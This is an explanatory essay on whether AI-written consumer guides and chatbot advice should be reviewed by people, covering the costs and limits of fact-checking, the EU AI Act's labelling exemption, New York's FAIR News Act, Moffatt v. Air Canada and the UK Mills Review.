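If reviewers add one error in every ten guides, the 500 guides contain 170 errors instead of 120. These additions matter most when the catch rate is high. With a 95% catch rate, 100 guides would contain four of the AI's errors and ten of the reviewers'.

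### When checking costs as much as writing

In the first SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people took an average of 3.4 minutes to compare two cars with an ordinary search engine and 1.6 minutes with the AI tool. Someone who used the AI tool and then checked everything with the search engine would need about five minutes, which is longer than using the search engine alone.

Fully checking an AI-drafted guide repeats the research a person would do to write it from scratch, which limits how much time the AI can save. Suppose a guide contains 40 facts and would take a person four hours to write, half of it spent on research. If each fact takes three minutes to check, a full check takes two hours, so even an instant AI draft saves at most half the time.

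Arena Group claimed that AI made its workflow more than ten times as efficient. A tenfold gain on a four-hour guide would leave 24 minutes for all the work, or 36 seconds per claim. That might be enough time to compare each claim with an attached source, but not to find the sources and look for missing conditions.

Review also takes more time per error caught as AI improves. In the example above, a two-hour review that catches 90% of errors removes 0.72 errors per guide, or one for every 2.8 hours of review. If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, catching each error would take 28 hours. That could still be worthwhile, but only if the errors would do enough damage.

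A simple estimate can help an editor decide which guides to check first:

loss from an error = readers × share who act on it × loss per person.

If a pension tax guide has 20,000 readers and one in 100 loses £300 by acting on a mistake, the total loss is £60,000. If a guide on when to book flights has as many readers and one in ten loses £2 by acting on a mistake, the total loss is £4,000. Both losses are well above an editor's pay for two hours, but the editor should review the pension guide first.

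The order of review should also reflect how likely an error is. A guide needs another check when the rules it covers have just changed, and more time when few reliable pages cover the subject. Advice about health, deadlines or irreversible decisions needs particular care, because a later correction may not help the reader. An editor with only half an hour for a guide should start with the figures, deadlines and conditions where a mistake could cause the largest losses.

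## Should human review be required, and who is responsible when it fails?

Requiring human review is easier to justify for published guides than for chatbots' direct answers, because one check of a guide can protect thousands of readers. But neither EU law nor the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 requires review. EU law lets publishers of certain AI-written texts either review or label them, and New York's bill covers only labelling. People who lose money because of wrong advice have the strongest claim when a company's own chatbot misdescribed the company's product.

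### Why not leave it to publishers?

Review removes some errors that readers would miss. A saver who has never heard of the Lifetime ISA limit can't notice that a guide left it out. Even the doctors who caught only about one faulty AI draft in three did better than that.

That is a good reason for publishers to review their guides, but the case for requiring review by law also depends on their not doing enough of it voluntarily. Readers can't tell a checked guide from an unchecked one, so a publisher that spends two hours on each guide gains little if a rival spends two minutes and prints the same "reviewed by our editors" notice. CNET and Arena Group both gave readers similar assurances about guides that contained serious mistakes. A legal requirement would at least make every publisher bear the expense of review.

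Publishers can also drop their own rules. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a US journalists' union, complained that newsrooms "can change them at will, and they're not enforceable" (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026).

The other main argument is about accountability. If a named person is responsible for a guide, readers who find a mistake know whom to contact, and the named person has a reason to check the figures before approving them. Invented bylines like those in the Belgian Elle remove both benefits.

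### When sign-off becomes a formality

When human review is required, people can sign off on work without checking it. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that people can't do the oversight these policies ask of them, and that the policies give officials a false sense of security about faulty systems. In an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green wrote that policymakers "must acknowledge and engage with the limits of human oversight". Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises a similar doubt about more recent US policies for government AI.

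Green's objection is weaker for consumer guides, as long as the editor has time to look up facts such as the ISA limit. Government algorithms often make predictions that a judge can't check this way, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses that condition as a formula. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of texts to review in a given period, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. Two editors with 30 hours a week each for checking have 60 hours between them. If a full check takes two hours, they can check 30 guides. If the publisher wants 120 guides a week, each gets 30 minutes, and the editors will have to skip most of the checks even if they sign every guide.

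Naito cites research on patent examiners that provides some evidence of this. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring doesn't solve the problem for long if output keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity buys

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

Naito's argument is about fields such as patents and scientific publishing, where anybody can submit work and reviewers can't control how much arrives. But a publisher can produce fewer guides. Whether a review requirement leads to real checks or empty signatures therefore depends largely on whether it makes publishers produce only as many guides as their reviewers have time to check.

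Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public approval. Public approval would make little sense for a savings guide and would be alarming for a newspaper, but a regulator or trade body could ask for the evidence. A publisher that claims to review its guides could plant errors in some drafts and report how many its editors found. This would answer much of Green's objection, because an editor who approves drafts without reading them would find almost none of the errors.

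### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. As the human nearest to the failure, that person shields the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields passengers from the force of a crash. Elish's examples included the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

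An editor with nine minutes for each article is in a similar position. If a wrong pension rule gets through, the publisher can truthfully say that a person approved it and blame human error, as Microsoft did over its guide to Ottawa, and people may never ask who set the nine-minute limit.

Reviewers can still be to blame. Marco Buscaglia and the newspapers that printed the summer reading list without reading it share the blame for its invented books.

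The best reply to Elish is to hold someone more senior responsible. The UK's Senior Managers Regime already does this in financial firms. It makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, found that the regime works well when AI makes recommendations and people decide. It works less well when AI acts continuously and people only monitor it, because managers then struggle to show that they have meaningful control.

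Publishing a guide is in the easier category because nothing appears until somebody releases it. A similar rule for publishers could make the editor-in-chief responsible for the number of guides, the time allowed for each, and the choice of reviewers. The reviewer would still be responsible for doing the check honestly.

### Who goes without advice?

Review also costs money and takes time, which could leave people with less advice. According to Mills, only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. Without free answers, even imperfect ones, many of the others might get no advice at all.

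This objection is stronger when fewer people read each text. Suppose an editor costs £30 an hour and takes two hours to check a guide. With 20,000 readers, the check costs 0.3p per reader, which is too little to justify skipping it. With 50 readers, it costs £1.20 each, and a publisher might drop the guide. Guides on unusual subjects, such as a benefit that few people can claim, would be at risk, and their readers have the fewest alternatives. A sensible requirement would let publishers label such a guide as unchecked instead of withdrawing it.

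A direct answer has one reader, so the sums are far worse. In the Citizens Advice trial, drafting and review took about four minutes per answer. More than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to OpenAI. If each of them asked one question and each answer took a reviewer four minutes, the work would take

230,000,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 15 million hours a week,

or about 440,000 people working 35 hours a week, for health questions alone. Requiring review of every direct answer would amount to banning most of them.

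A rule that covered only guides could lead publishers to produce fewer of them. Some readers would then turn to chatbots, whose answers nobody reviews, and the chatbots would have fewer reliable pages to draw on. Review can also delay corrections, though this matters less often. When the chancellor scrapped the cash ISA cut, waiting for a reviewer kept the wrong rule online longer. Publishers can handle this by taking down the old figure at once and reviewing the full update afterwards.

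### The EU's choice between review and a label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, a labelling rule with an exemption, is the closest thing to a review requirement for AI-written guides. Organisations that use AI to produce text informing the public "on matters of public interest" must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The article, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, exempts text that has undergone "human review or editorial control" and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility.

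The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*. The law firm Reed Smith notes an extension to 2 December for Article 50(2), but that part covers the marks AI developers must build into their systems' output, not publishers' labels. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, says that breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

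Whether a consumer guide needs a label depends on its subject. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines of 20 July, matters of public interest include public health, consumer safety, and economic or financial developments open to public debate. The guidelines don't mention savings guides or product reviews, so some of the entries below are inferred from their examples.

| AI-written text | Label needed if nobody reviews it? | Basis |
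|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle article on how diets affect a disease | Yes | Commission's example |
| Product description with no claims about health, safety or sustainability | No | Commission's example |
| Chatbot's news summary for one user | No | Commission's example |
| Guide to the safety of babies' cots | Probably | Consumer safety is on the list |
| Guide to a tax change under public debate | Probably | Economic developments are on the list |
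| Guide to closing a bank account | Unclear | Useful to readers, but hardly a subject of debate |
| List of the best robot vacuum cleaners | Probably not | Close to a product description |

Whether Article 50(4) requires a label or human review does not depend on the risk to the reader. An AI summary of a town council's decision needs one or the other even if nobody could lose money by relying on it, while a list of shops that includes a fake one may need neither. A chatbot's direct answer is not covered, however dangerous it is, because the Commission counts text as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it.

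The Commission defines review much more strictly than many publishers practise it. At least one person with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Alternatively, an editor with the power to approve, change or reject the text can exercise control over its substance. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval and a policy that exists only on paper do not count. The exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to change the substance after sign-off.

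Of the four jobs called review, copy-editing and a bare sign-off would therefore fail the test. An AI checker would also fail, even if it found more errors than the person who signs, though a reviewer could use one. Fact-checking would pass if the checker knew the subject. But the Commission requires at minimum a check that the content is accurate, so a reviewer might meet that requirement without noticing that the £4,000 Lifetime ISA limit is missing.

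The exemption also depends on how the publisher reviewed the text, not on how many errors the reviewer caught. If CNET's editors genuinely tried to check the facts in their AI-written money guides, similar guides might qualify today despite their errors.

The publisher must make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. The responsible party can be a company or a post such as editor-in-chief, so the junior employee who checked the guide doesn't have to be publicly identified with a mistake. This partly addresses Elish's concern.

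Publishers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but Reed Smith reports that it has now been formally approved as adequate. The Commission warns that organisations that don't sign it may face more requests for information. An earlier draft asked publishers to record the editor-in-chief's identity, an overview of the measures for checking texts, the date of approval and a reference to the final version, according to SJF and NJ's *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026), a submission by journalists' unions. Such records would show that somebody approved the guide before it went online, but not how long the check took or what it found.

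Publishers have a reason to claim the exemption from labeling. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not the text was true. A publisher can avoid the label by reviewing the text properly, or by claiming to have reviewed it and hoping that no regulator checks.

### New York's bill

The first two versions of New York's FAIR News Act, listed in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025), contained a section called "Oversight of artificial intelligence systems", but the final version has only transparency requirements and enforcement provisions. The Post-Journal (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Patricia Fahy, on an apparently AI-generated story that said the bill had passed when she had only just introduced it.

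The FAIR News Act was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on 1 October, when R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) appeared. She has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and it would take effect 60 days after she signed. On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI services to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she objected because the bill covered all generative AI regardless of context, including creative work. That objection may not apply to the FAIR News Act, which covers only news media.

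Under the bill, news outlets would have to label content "substantially" created by AI. The state's attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, and ask a court to stop publication. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, points out that the bill doesn't define "substantially". The bill defines news media broadly enough to include newsletters and podcasts, so it could also cover consumer guides on a news site.

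The bill exempts content that qualifies for copyright. In the US, that requires enough human authorship, which is a poor substitute for checking the facts. An AI-written guide might qualify if an editor rewrote it in a livelier style without checking anything, but probably wouldn't if the editor confirmed that every figure was right and changed nothing.

Opponents object mainly on free speech grounds. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill forces news outlets to adopt the government's message and could let officials block publication. Requiring review would make this problem worse than requiring a label does, because the state would regulate how editors work as well as what they disclose. The US Supreme Court has long restricted government interference in editing, so it might strike down a European-style definition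 of proper review.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

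Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. AI companies ask their users to do roughly this kind of checking.

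The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company describing its own fares to its own customer. Someone who got the same wrong answer from ChatGPT would have a harder case, because OpenAI doesn't sell the ticket and tells users to check important information.

Readers of a published guide may have an even weaker claim. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on a reference book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A US federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy, but said a publisher could choose to take on that duty. A guide that promises expert fact-checking might therefore give an injured reader a better argument than one that promises nothing, which could discourage publishers from describing their checks.

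Court cases about AI Overviews have so far offered consumers little guidance. In September 2025, a regional court in Frankfurt rejected a doctors' association's request for an order against an AI Overview about cosmetic surgery. The court found that the text as a whole was not false, but accepted that false information in an AI Overview could in principle break competition law. In the US, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview contained a false claim that the state attorney general was suing the company. Both cases concern harm to businesses or professionals rather than to a reader who followed bad advice. Such a reader would first have to prove what the AI Overview contained, which is difficult when the text can change between searches.

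### What the Mills Review proposes

In the UK, compensation for bad financial advice depends on whether the law counts it as advice. A personal recommendation based on a person's circumstances normally requires authorisation from the FCA, but general guidance does not. A general-purpose chatbot can produce something very similar to a personal recommendation without being authorised. Many users mistakenly expect formal protection if such advice goes wrong.

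Which? notes that the Mills Review discussed compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice, but that consumers can't yet get it. None of the review's seven priority recommendations would create a compensation scheme, though Mills points out that general consumer law may help in some cases. The first recommendation is that the FCA spend three to six months examining how people use general-purpose AI for their finances and what harm could follow. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to extend its powers, or leave the rules alone.

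In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Fatchett (2026) challenges the FCA's position that users of these tools are not receiving regulated advice. By October an FCA board member was describing the regulatory boundary as increasingly blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA was adding six of the review's recommendations to its existing work and urging AI companies to make their chatbots' limits clearer.

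Clearer limits might correct some users' beliefs about compensation, but they won't help somebody who has already lost money. Applying the rules for advisers to chatbots would help, but companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse personal questions. People who can afford an adviser would lose little, while others could lose their only source of personal guidance.

### Alternatives to reviewing everything

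Publishing error rates for both chatbots and guides would help readers choose between services, but people would have to agree on what to count. The same answers can score 90% on average marks and 43% under all-pass grading, and companies would prefer the first. An outside body would need to choose the questions, keep them secret until the test and mark the answers for both accuracy and completeness. Even then, readers still couldn't tell from an average whether the answer on their screen was wrong.

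Sampling audits cost much less than universal review. A publisher with 1,000 guides could have outside experts check 60 at random. At two hours each, that is 120 hours instead of 2,000. If a share p of all the guides has a serious error,

chance that the audit finds none = (1 − p)⁶⁰.

If 5% of the guides are seriously wrong, the audit has about a 5% chance of finding none of them, so a clean audit is good evidence that the true share is below 5%. If 1% are seriously wrong, which is ten of the publisher's guides, the audit would miss all ten more than half the time. An audit also doesn't help people who read a faulty guide outside the sample, unless the results lead the publisher to check the rest. It works best as a test of the review process, especially if the auditors also see the AI drafts and can calculate the share of errors that reviewers caught.

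A third approach is to hold publishers and AI companies liable for harmful mistakes and let them decide how to prevent such mistakes. This would address the New York State Broadcasters Association's objection that the state's bill bases liability on the tools used rather than on accuracy, so that a true story could break the law. A publisher could then use experts, AI checkers or both, depending on which caught the most errors for the money.

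But liability only works if people claim. Suppose a mistake in a pension guide costs 200 readers £300 each, or £60,000 in total. If four of them notice, connect the loss with the guide and win their money back, the publisher pays £1,200, or 2% of the damage. Higher fines or group claims could narrow the gap, though they might also deter small publishers from covering useful subjects.

It would be better to require human review wherever acting on a mistake could injure the reader or cause a large loss that is hard to reverse. Requiring it only for high-stakes subjects, such as pension transfers, medicines, debt and legal deadlines, would focus editors' time, but the risk doesn't depend on subject alone. A shopping guide can recommend an unsafe cot, and advice to pay off the most expensive debt first is dangerous only for someone who is behind with the rent.

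The same test could determine when a chatbot passes a question to a person. Citizens Advice can have a supervisor check every AI-drafted answer because it handles far fewer questions than ChatGPT. An AI company could offer the same for a narrow set of questions, such as whether to transfer a pension, and let the chatbot answer questions about the ISA limit without review. But the chatbot would have to identify the dangerous questions, and people often leave out the detail that makes a question dangerous.
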